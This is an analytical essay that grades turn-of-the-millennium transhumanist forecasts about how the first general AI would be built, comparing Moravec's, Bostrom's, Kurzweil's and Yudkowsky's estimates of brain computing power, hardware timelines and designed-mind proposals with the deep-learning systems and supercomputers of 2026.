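# Grading turn-of-the-millennium predictions about how the first general AI would be built

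## Who made the predictions, and how they can be graded

A general AI is a machine that can do most of the intellectual work humans can do, rather than a single task such as playing chess. Between about 1993 and 2005, a few writers tried to predict how people would build the first one. Most of them belonged to or were close to the transhumanist movement, which wants to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. The writers argued over whether programmers would design the machine's mind by hand, copy it from the brain or breed it through artificial evolution. They also argued over how much computing power it would need, who would build it, how fast it would improve itself, and whether its makers could keep it under control.

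The forecasters had little evidence. Deep Blue, the most famous AI of the period, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do almost nothing else. Speech-to-text programs had only just become good enough to sell. As of December 2026, there is far more evidence, and it bears directly on many of the old forecasts.

### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

Much of the argument took place by email. Max More and Tom Morrow started *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. The institute's Extropians mailing list first introduced many people to transhumanist ideas. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, thought the list was perhaps the most important thing the institute ran. Bostrom found the postings very uneven in quality but thought the best were well ahead of anything in print. Bostrom was not a neutral judge, having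 founded the World Transhumanist Association with David Pearce in 1998 to give the same movement a more academic footing and, before long, a journal.

In April 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen, announced an offshoot of the Extropians mailing list for people who wanted to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence as fast as possible. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, relayed long-standing complaints that the Extropians list had too little discussion of what to do now, nobody with the resources to do it, and too many poor posts. The first email on another list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), went out on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. SL4 had moderators, and Yudkowsky (2002) explained in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* that advanced topics were preferred to going over the basics again.

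Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on 27 July 2000. By MIRI's own account, the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky came to see only between 2000 and 2003 that getting such an AI to share human values was a separate problem, which researchers now call alignment. Timelines differs slightly in saying that the institute's stated purpose from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", where "Friendly" already refers to safety. On either account, the founders meant to build the AI they wrote about, so some of their texts are plans as much as predictions.

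The forecasters came from a small circle. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, which announces a searchable archive, reproduces a list of notable members that includes four of the eight forecasters whose views matter most here: Bostrom, Robin Hanson, Ray Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky is also on it. Agreement among members of this circle is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, because they had access to the same arguments. Their disagreements are more useful, since they show what else an informed person could have predicted at the time.

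### The forecasters

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, popularized the word "Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, used it for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence arrives and old ways of forecasting stop working. Vinge thought that computers or large networks might become superhumanly intelligent, or that people might gain the same powers through close links with machines or through biology.

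Two of the forecasters reasoned mainly from trends in hardware. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing a brain does and predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) that this amount would become cheap in the 2020s. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil treated the falling price of computing as one case of a general law of technological progress. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil was confident that researchers would reverse engineer the human brain and build on the result by 2029.

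In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined a hardware forecast with a view about software. He made the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, and expected it to come from artificial neural networks that would learn somewhat as a child does. Yudkowsky doubted that simple learning principles plus a lot of hardware would be enough. In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), he proposed that programmers design a "seed AI", a program that would start below human level but could understand and improve its own code.

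Ben Goertzel, an AI entrepreneur, also favoured deliberate design. He became the Singularity Institute's director of research in 2007 and led OpenCog, a general-AI project that began with code and designs from the company Novamente. Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, wanted artificial evolution to shape neural networks directly in electronic hardware. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected machine intelligence too, but doubted it would transform the world in days or weeks.

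### How engineers make current AI

Every later grade depends on what engineers actually built. Its core is a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The results go to the next layer of units. The weights determine what the network does. They start out random, so the output is random at first too.

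Training replaces the random weights with useful ones. Engineers choose a measure of error, the loss *L*, which is large when the network's output is bad. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, in one backward pass through the network, how much *L* would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight *w* a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

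new *w* = old *w* − η × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the step size, and ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope that backpropagation has found. The computer repeats this update an enormous number of times. No programmer sets the weights by hand, and a large model has far too many for anyone to try.

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network design that suits text especially well. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In each layer of a language model, the network scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from each in proportion to its score. This step, called attention, lets the network connect a pronoun late in a paragraph to a name near its beginning. It also lets the computer process all the positions in a text at once during training. Graphics chips do this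 kind of work quickly, so engineers could train much larger networks on much more text.

The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. The network reads a vast amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that does come next, the loss is −log *p*. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a high loss. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Some grasp of physics or programming makes it easier to guess the next word of a physics textbook or a computer program, and gradient descent strengthens whatever inside the network helps with the guess.

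A pretrained model continues text but doesn't necessarily do what a user wants, so developers also train it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, and each attempt is scored using people's preferences between answers or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Training then makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely. Because this training starts from the pretrained weights, it adjusts abilities the model largely already has.

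The last step needs little new theory. To make an agent, engineers put the model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, for example to search the web or run a program. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to write the next command. Agents can go on like this for hours, correcting their own errors.

### How general the systems are

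A single model from this process can now debug a program, translate a contract, explain a medical report and work through a proof. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, as the human contestants do.

People still dispute whether such systems count as general AI, partly because they weigh breadth and reliability differently. A single model can work across many subjects, but it sometimes makes false statements with complete confidence. Much of the dispute is about how to interpret the word "most" in the definition, which no single test result will settle. Bostrom's term "superintelligence" sets a higher bar. He defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field",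 including social skills and general wisdom, so a high score in a mathematics contest is not enough to show it.

It is reasonable to grade the forecasts about method now, despite the dispute over whether today's systems count as general AI, because these systems come much closer to it than anything that hand-written knowledge or simulated evolution has produced. Someone who expects deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) to stall short of general AI and another method to overtake it should treat those grades as provisional.

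### Which forecasts can be graded now

Forecasts about method can now be tested, and so can most forecasts about resources and builders, because engineers know how they trained their models, roughly how much computing the work took, and which organisations paid for it. Forecasts about containment can be only partly tested. Developers' conduct is on record, including how freely they have connected their models to the outside world. But when Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical", he imagined a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards, and nobody has yet had to confine such a system.

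The later stages of takeoff, when AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable, have also not happened yet. We therefore cannot answer Vinge's question about what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity began.

Vinge wrote of the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". The first half was right, since 2005 passed without it, and the second half has four years to run. The abstract of the same paper gives an earlier deadline: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Those thirty years ended in March 2023. A defender could reply that the means, such as transformers and fast chips, existed by then and that people had not finished using them. Because the word "means" leaves room for that reply, the abstract's forecast is worse than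 the one in the body, though it sounds firmer.

Some dates were deadlines rather than forecasts. Yudkowsky wanted the seed AI project to finish by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to get ahead of more destructive technologies, above all nanotechnology. He stated explicitly that these were not the most likely dates, and that he was "describing how to change" the future rather than projecting it. One can fairly grade only the beliefs on which his plan rested, such as the belief that a seed AI would take "a tremendous amount of original, brilliant coding and architectural design".

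### The rules and the four verdicts

Grading starts from the exact wording and date of each claim, because the forecasters kept changing their minds. Yudkowsky marked much of his plan obsolete within a year of publishing it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recounts that his estimate of the computing power needed to match a brain rose from one trillion operations per second in the 1970s to 100 trillion in the 1990s. His estimate can therefore look good or bad depending on which year's figure is quoted.

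The next step is to ask what would have counted against the claim when its author made it. If nothing would have, the claim cannot be graded. Much of this literature fails this test, and later reviewers of forecasters' records have had the same problem.

A claim that holds up should be compared with what rival forecasters were predicting in the same years. Predicting in 1998 that computers would get faster deserves little credit, because almost everyone expected it. A correct prediction deserves much more credit if well-informed contemporaries got the same question wrong.

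Each prediction then gets one of four verdicts. It *held* if its main content came true, within its time limit if it had one. It *held in part* if only some of its separable claims came true. It *failed* if events contradicted it or its time limit passed before it came true. It is *still open* if the events that would decide it have not happened yet, as with Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030.

Whether a prediction came true doesn't settle whether its author's reasoning was right, so the reasoning has to be graded separately. For example, in the mid-1980s Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10 trillion operations per second, then his figure for a brain, by about 2020 or 2030. A decade later he had raised the requirement tenfold and cut the price of the machine tenfold, but he still arrived at about 2030 because the cost of computing had begun to fall faster. If a date like that turns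 out right, the reasoning may have been sound, or its errors may have cancelled out by luck.

Vinge's remark that "Large computer networks (and their associated users) may 'wake up'" as a superhuman intelligence is an example of a claim that cannot be graded, so this report gives it no verdict. A reader in 2026 could call it a success because today's models learned from text that millions of internet users wrote, or a failure because no network became intelligent merely by growing and connecting more people. Vinge does not say what a network would do once awake that it had not done before, and because he wrote "may", the remark would not be wrong even if no network ever woke up.

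Moravec's 1998 paper has a better candidate, the prediction that big computers at the factory would "process large training sets under careful human supervision", and that the results would then be "copied into myriads of individual robots with more modest processors". This could have been wrong in at least two ways. Programmers might have kept writing most of the content by hand, or each machine might have had to learn for itself, as animals do. Bostrom suggested a rival possibility the same year, that machines might learn by interacting with human adults and with objects around them.

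Moravec correctly predicted the division between training and use. Developers train a model once, on an enormous collection of data and a very large computer, and then run many copies of it, each on a small fraction of that hardware. He was also right about the reason, which is that what one machine has learned can be copied to another. He was wrong about where the copies would run, since most are in data centres rather than in robots. It is less clear how much credit he deserves, because the speech recognition programs of 1998 already reached their buyers fully trained, as he pointed out himself, so he was extending an existing practice.

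## Forecasts from computing power

Moravec and Bostrom both tried to predict when general AI would arrive by working out when computers would match the speed of a brain if they kept improving at the same rate. Both blamed slow computers for AI's poor record, though neither thought speed alone was sufficient. Moravec calculated that from 1960 to 1990 the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS (one million instructions a second), which he considered barely the power of an insect. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful over those years, but AI researchers saw almost none of the gain because they could afford only cheaper and cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and by 1998 programs could read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

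Bostrom used the same history to answer people who took AI's past failures as evidence that it would never work. A program with an insect's computing power could hardly have shown human intelligence, so its failure is weak evidence about what a program could do on a machine as powerful as a brain. He and Moravec needed an estimate of the brain's computing power to turn that argument into a forecast.

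### Two estimates of the brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points, and picks out edges and motion at every point. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

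The last step is the weakest, because Moravec scaled up by size. He put the retina at 100 million neurons and the brain at 100 billion, so scaling by neurons would have multiplied the retina's figure by only 1,000. That would have given 10¹² instructions a second, a hundredth of his estimate. He also admitted that his estimate, which works out at 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, was probably too low to simulate real neurons. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduced what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

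Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. When playing chess, Deep Blue did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his figure for a brain, and it played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no independent measure of that efficiency, so the check could not rule out a brain estimate ten times higher.

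Bostrom counted signals instead. He multiplied the number of neurons by the number of synapses (the junctions between neurons) that each one has, the signals a synapse carries each second, and the bits in each signal:

10¹¹ neurons × 5 × 10³ synapses × 10² signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ bits a second

Bostrom rounded this down to 10¹⁷ and counted each bit as one operation. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, since large groups of neurons often fire together, making their signals redundant. He therefore used 10¹⁷ as the upper end of his range and Moravec's 10¹⁴, a thousand times smaller, as the lower end.

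Bostrom's upper estimate later looked less certain. In an October 2005 postscript, he discussed the Blue Brain project, in which a Swiss institute and IBM were trying to simulate a small column of brain tissue in software. Simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200 times his upper estimate. But Blue Brain's engineers wanted to reproduce the biology, and an intelligent machine may not need most of that detail.

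### When supercomputers reached the estimates

Bostrom used Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at a regular interval, to turn estimates of the brain's computing power into dates. He considered doubling intervals of 12 and 18 months. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Reaching the lower brain estimate from that speed would take about 6 doublings, and reaching the upper one would take about 16.

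| Brain estimate (operations a second) | Doublings needed | Date at 12 or 18 months each | Bostrom's dates | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6 | 2004 or 2007 | 2004 to 2008 | March 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16 | 2014 or 2022 | 2015 to 2024 | June 2018 |

Most of Bostrom's dates are a year or two later than his own premises imply, but this doesn't affect the grade. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower mark. LLNL, the American weapons laboratory that housed it, announced a speed of 135.3 trillion operations a second when engineers had installed only half the machine. Bostrom wrote in his October postscript that computers had overtaken Moravec's estimate. TOP500's *November 2005* (2005), an edition of the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, listed the finished machine at 280.6 trillion and no other system above 100 trillion.

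Supercomputers took another thirteen years to reach the upper mark. China's Sunway TaihuLight held first place for two years at 93 petaflops, or 9.3 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, just short of Bostrom's figure. According to ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018), the American machine Summit was the first to pass 100 petaflops, at 122.3.

Both of Bostrom's hardware forecasts came true. Between December 1997 and June 2018, the record speed doubled about every 15 months on average, halfway between his two rates. The forecast for 10¹⁴ deserves little credit because it extended a trend by only a few years, and most people expected that trend to continue. The forecast for 10¹⁷ deserves more because there was more doubt that the trend would last long enough. Moravec noted that in 1996 scientific magazines and major newspapers had published concerns that progress in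 electronics might end within a decade. Bostrom himself doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, so his later dates fell after the period for which he trusted his method.

Bostrom also gave a good reason to expect continued growth, namely that engineers could connect great numbers of moderately fast processors. The current record holder, China's LineShine, has nearly 13.8 million processor cores. Moravec also expected components that exploit quantum interference to start taking over the chips, but that prediction failed, and manufacturers kept improving the ordinary silicon transistor.

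One of Bostrom's later forecasts was more precise, but he was lucky. Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, predicted that supercomputers would reach the upper estimate before 2019, and Summit did so six months before that deadline. He appears to have started from IBM's plan for a Blue Gene machine that would exceed 10¹⁵ operations a second by about 2005, and to have assumed that speeds would double every two years after that. The Blue Gene/L of 2005 had less than a third of the planned speed. Record speeds then doubled about every 17 months, faster than he had assumed, so the two errors cancelled out.

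Growth has since slowed to the rate he assumed. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives LineShine's speed as 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That is about 18 times Summit's speed after more than eight years, or one doubling every two years. Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November 2026 list were new, the fewest ever.

### Home computers and Kurzweil's dates

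Moravec thought the dates for supercomputers hardly mattered. He asked why anyone would devote a scarce machine worth twenty million dollars to making a single "ersatz-human", since real people were plentiful and cheap. He expected AI research to wait until a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000, and predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

That hardware forecast came true about five years early. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999 and performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second at standard 32-bit precision. Much cheaper cards reach the same speed at the lower precision that is sufficient for neural networks. An arithmetic operation on a graphics card isn't quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the brain estimate.

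Moravec's economic argument failed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported Anthropic's statement that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, about the price of the supercomputers that Moravec thought nobody would spare. A company can afford this because it gets millions of copies of the model for the price of one training run. Moravec had predicted this kind of copying, but he didn't take it into account when he considered who would pay for a big computer.

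Moravec also predicted the order in which computers would overtake people. He compared the growth of computing power to a flood that had already covered arithmetic, was then reaching chess and theorem proving, and would cover movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction last. He was right that computers would master difficult mathematics before they could move and handle objects as well as people do. But conversation, a large part of social interaction, turned out to be much easier for them than his comparison implied.

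Kurzweil made a bolder forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain's computing power by about 2020. He estimated that power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) used 10¹⁶ and kept the date. The prediction failed. Nvidia's RTX 3080, which went on sale in 2020 for $699, performs about 3 × 10¹³ operations a second at standard precision, several hundred times fewer than either estimate. It is faster at lower precision but still falls short of both.

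In the 2005 book Kurzweil also predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and that the Singularity would come in 2045. In a Turing test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Kurzweil had bet on the 2029 date in 2002 against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that give each judge two hours with each candidate. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran five-minute conversations. Their judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play a persona. A five-minute test is much easier to pass than a two-hour one, so the 2029 forecast is still open, but it looks far more plausible now than it did in 2005. The 2045 forecast is also still open.

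### The cost of training

Moravec and Bostrom estimated how fast a computer must be to run a mind. They did not estimate what it would cost to produce one. That cost is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model it is roughly

training compute = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

because each token takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more for backpropagation.

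OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed far more computing to train than it needs to run. It has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Blue Gene/L, running at its full speed of 2005, could in principle have run GPT-3 at about 800 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. Training it on the same machine would have taken about 35 years, whereas Summit could have done it in a month. So computers can be fast enough to run a system long before they are fast enough to train it. The childlike learning that Bostrom expected would take years even at a brain's speed, but he did not estimate how much computing it would need.

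Developers' budgets grew as chips improved. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning in 2012, took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train on two graphics cards. GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 600,000 times as many. Over those eight years, the fastest supercomputer became only about 24 times faster. Most of the difference arose because developers bought far more chips, ran them for longer and chose chips specialised for neural networks. Rising revenue and funding have since let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

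Bostrom wrote in 1998 that even massive extra funding would buy only a modest increase in computing power in the short term. He was thinking of supercomputers, on which governments already spent close to $100 million each. AI researchers were spending so little on computing that they could increase their spending enormously.

Algorithms also improved, and forecasts based on hardware leave this out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency had improved about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year.

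These figures are much less certain than the speed of a supercomputer. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates algorithmic progress at sixtyfold a year for developers catching up with an existing model. One reader objected that the estimate relies on models such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so almost any successor would look like a great advance.

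There may be no single true rate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. This partly supports Moravec, who argued that AI improves at the pace researchers get faster hardware, because without big computers researchers could not benefit from such methods or easily discover that they work.

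Over shorter periods, though, hardware is a poor guide to AI progress. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The supercomputer rankings show no similar jump. Capability also depends on more than pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic had improved them through reinforcement learning.

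### Is the match with Claude luck?

Bostrom's upper estimate can be converted into training compute by asking how many operations a brain performs while a person grows up and learns a profession. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so

10¹⁷ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁶ operations

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. It may not cover Anthropic's largest models, which Vladimir Nesov guessed, in a reply to that post, had used more.

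Much of the agreement with Bostrom's 1998 estimate is luck. Moravec's estimate, converted in the same way, gives 10²³ operations, about a third of the computation used to train GPT-3. The Blue Brain figure gives 2 × 10²⁸. Almost any leading language model since 2020 would fall within a range that wide, including many that nobody would call a general AI. The thirty-year period is also arbitrary, although using ten years instead would only cut the result to a third.

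A bigger problem is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. If a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ operations in 2026, it would have taken far more a few years earlier and should take fewer a few years from now. A fixed property of the brain can therefore match the requirement only briefly. The two totals also cover different things. A child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped and learns from a modest amount of speech, while a language model starts from random weights and is trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

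Still, the brain was a better guide than the main alternative. Moravec recalled a "lingering opinion" among AI researchers that the computers of the early decades should have been powerful enough, given the right program. A computer running at 1 MIPS for thirty years performs about 10¹⁵ operations, a hundred million times fewer than even Moravec's estimate implies. Nobody has produced anything close to a general AI with that little computation. Moravec and Bostrom were right that AI needed vastly more computing power and about roughly when it would arrive, but they had no good way to tell which point in their thousandfold range mattered.

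Errors in the brain estimates hurt the predicted dates less than one might expect, because computing power grows exponentially. A thousandfold error is ten doublings, which moves the date by only 10 to 15 years at Bostrom's rates. A date can therefore be about right even when the brain estimate behind it is badly wrong.

Bostrom distinguished between having enough hardware for AI and having AI. In October 2005, when hardware had already passed the lower mark, he wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In March 2008 he explained in another postscript that he had meant only to set out the case for superintelligence in the first third of the century, and that one could also make a case against it. Overall, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Whether it will arrive by then is still unknown, and neither outcome will prove him right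 or wrong because he gave a probability.

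## The designed mind: modules, levels and a new programming language

A computer as fast as a brain still needs a program, and Yudkowsky expected that program to be very hard to write. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he denied that "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware" would produce AI, and he thought that combining simple principles with a great store of knowledge would fail too. He thought that a mind needed many specialised parts and that people would have to design the most basic ones.

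### Domain modules

The Plan's basic part was the domain module, or "domdule", a piece of software that let the AI think about one subject. It had to represent the subject in data structures, notice simple facts about it, understand how those facts served a goal, and invent designs that achieved one. Yudkowsky's example was a company's cash flow. A programmer would write data structures for the payments and many small routines that each attached one kind of note to the data, such as a similarity or a likely cause. The AI would already have modules for goals and for cause and effect, and could combine them with the new one. If it had learned to spot anomalies in another subject, it could, with some practice, spot them in cash flow too.

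Yudkowsky planned to build the framework that held the modules together, which he called Aicore, in stages. In Aicore One, programmers would write the modules by hand, and he suspected that two modules would cooperate only if whoever wrote one knew about the other. Aicore Two would absorb the most popular modules and let AIs around the world exchange what they had learned. In Aicore Three, the modules would learn to connect themselves. The last stage, Elisson, would be the seed AI.

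In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) proposed that programmers start very small, writing a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand and then working up to "three sets of four billiard balls" and "number". Next they would delete the symbol for "three" and see whether the AI could re-form the symbol in a simulated world where it was useful. He guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe at about the stage when it could string together thoughts from ready-made patterns. The institute never built this AI, so nobody tested whether the early steps would lead to the later ones.

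### Flare

Yudkowsky also wanted a better programming language. The Singularity Institute (2001) proposed Flare as the first "annotative" language, which would let a person or a program attach notes to any piece of code. In LISP, a language AI researchers had long favoured, programs are lists, and an item's role often depends on its position, so inserting one item can change what the others mean. Flare would give every item a name, using XML, a standard format for labelled data. An AI could then attach to a function a test of its speed or a note that it had no side effects, and consult these annotations when trying to improve the code.

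The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) predicted that programmers would solve problems in Flare that they could not realistically solve in any other language. But it also estimated that at least nine-tenths of the work on self-improving AI was cognitive science and had little to do with programming languages. Yudkowsky started with Flare anyway because it was easier to explain than a mind and more likely to attract volunteers, and because a success would give the institute credibility. He admitted feeling guilty about spending time on anything except AI.

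The institute launched the project in July 2001, with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge, and cancelled it in 2003, according to Timelines. The prediction about Flare failed, and Python became the main language of AI research. In the Plan, Yudkowsky had treated Python as a stopgap and dismissed anything less than the full version of Flare as "a hack" for doing AI. Python is slow, but it only organises the calculation, while specialised libraries do the arithmetic. A neural network also doesn't have to understand its own source code to learn, because training changes the weights and leaves the code unchanged.

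### From 2010 to 2008

The Plan included a schedule for reaching its 2010 target, though Yudkowsky called all its development times wild guesses. He hoped to have a version of Flare good enough for AI work within one or two years, and an Aicore program that "does something cool" within two or three. He conceded that his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt was a little unrealistic, because he did not expect many users until four years had passed, with six years left for the remaining work.

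A year later, Yudkowsky had moved the date to 2008. In an email, *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he said the main reason was that he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself on a Beowulf network" (a cluster of ordinary computers). He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so he reasoned that the brain uses its huge number of neurons mostly to do at once what a fast chip could do one step at a time. His old figure, like Bostrom's upper estimate, was 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the new one was between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴. But he gave no measurement of how much of the brain's work a chip could do this way.

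Samantha Atkins, another participant in the discussion, asked where she could find the design, the funding and the staff. Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had only said he thought he knew how to do it, and that producing them took time. This was more cautious than his first email, but still very different from the Plan, where he had argued that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. He had changed his mind about the size of the task because his theory had changed, but he had not built anything to test the new theory.

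The 2010 date in the Plan was a deadline, but the institute also made a forecast. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel quotes its 2001 prediction that its AI would become transhuman "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". This had not happened by 2020, so the forecast failed despite its fifteen-year range.

### Physics envy

Yudkowsky (2002) gave the fullest defence of the designed mind in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the hope of finding one simple process behind all intelligence, as physicists find one equation behind many different events. He objected that knowing a brain is made of neurons doesn't tell anyone how to build a mind, just as knowing a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them.

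Yudkowsky thought researchers kept returning to the same few methods, such as search, neural networks and artificial evolution, because each works on its own. A programmer can write a simple neural network without first building a memory or a sense of sight, so such methods spread easily, while more elaborate ones fall out of use when their projects end. His main example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky considered it the best AI yet made, but hardly anyone had reused its methods, apparently not even Lenat.

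The positive half of the argument came from evolutionary psychology. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of that field, argued that natural selection has filled the mind with mechanisms for particular problems and does not tend to favour simple, general designs. A complex organ depends on many genes at once. If an eye required five genes, and each occurred independently in 20% of people, only 1 person in 3,125 (0.2⁵) would have a complete eye. A species must therefore share nearly all of its complex machinery. Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study what separates a human from an amoeba, rather than what makes one person slightly cleverer than another. He added that people badly underestimate this machinery because they cannot observe it; they can remember a birthday party, for example, but not the brain activity that stored the memory.

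This is good evidence that the finished human mind is complex, but much weaker evidence that a designer must supply the complexity. Natural selection produced all of those mechanisms, and it is a simple process of copying, variation and survival. Yudkowsky could reply that evolution needed an immense number of trials. The argument would then depend on how much trial and error a computer can carry out, which cannot be worked out from the anatomy of the brain.

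### Designing a bicycle on five levels

Yudkowsky divided a mind into five levels, each dependent on the ones below it: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. To introduce them, he asked readers to imagine a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with rounded edges, and inferred that his mind had quickly settled two conflicts, first between a flat triangle and a solid bulb, and then between sharp corners and the knowledge that sharp glass cuts. The theory can also be applied to an AI designing a folding bicycle.

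The bottom level is code, the programs and data structures that programmers write directly. It corresponds to neurons in the brain. The bicycle designer's code would store shapes and divide the calculations among processors, but it would contain nothing specific to bicycles.

The next level is the sensory modalities, such as sight and touch. In sight, one layer of detectors picks out edges, and later layers use the results to find surfaces and objects. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write this level too. He wanted the detectors to also work in reverse, so that the AI could construct images as well as recognise them. An AI with a good sense of space could imagine turning a pedal and see it collide with a wheel, so it would not need a stored rule that a pedal cannot pass through a wheel. For early AIs, he recommended simple virtual worlds and senses designed to fit those worlds, instead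 of an imitation of human sight.

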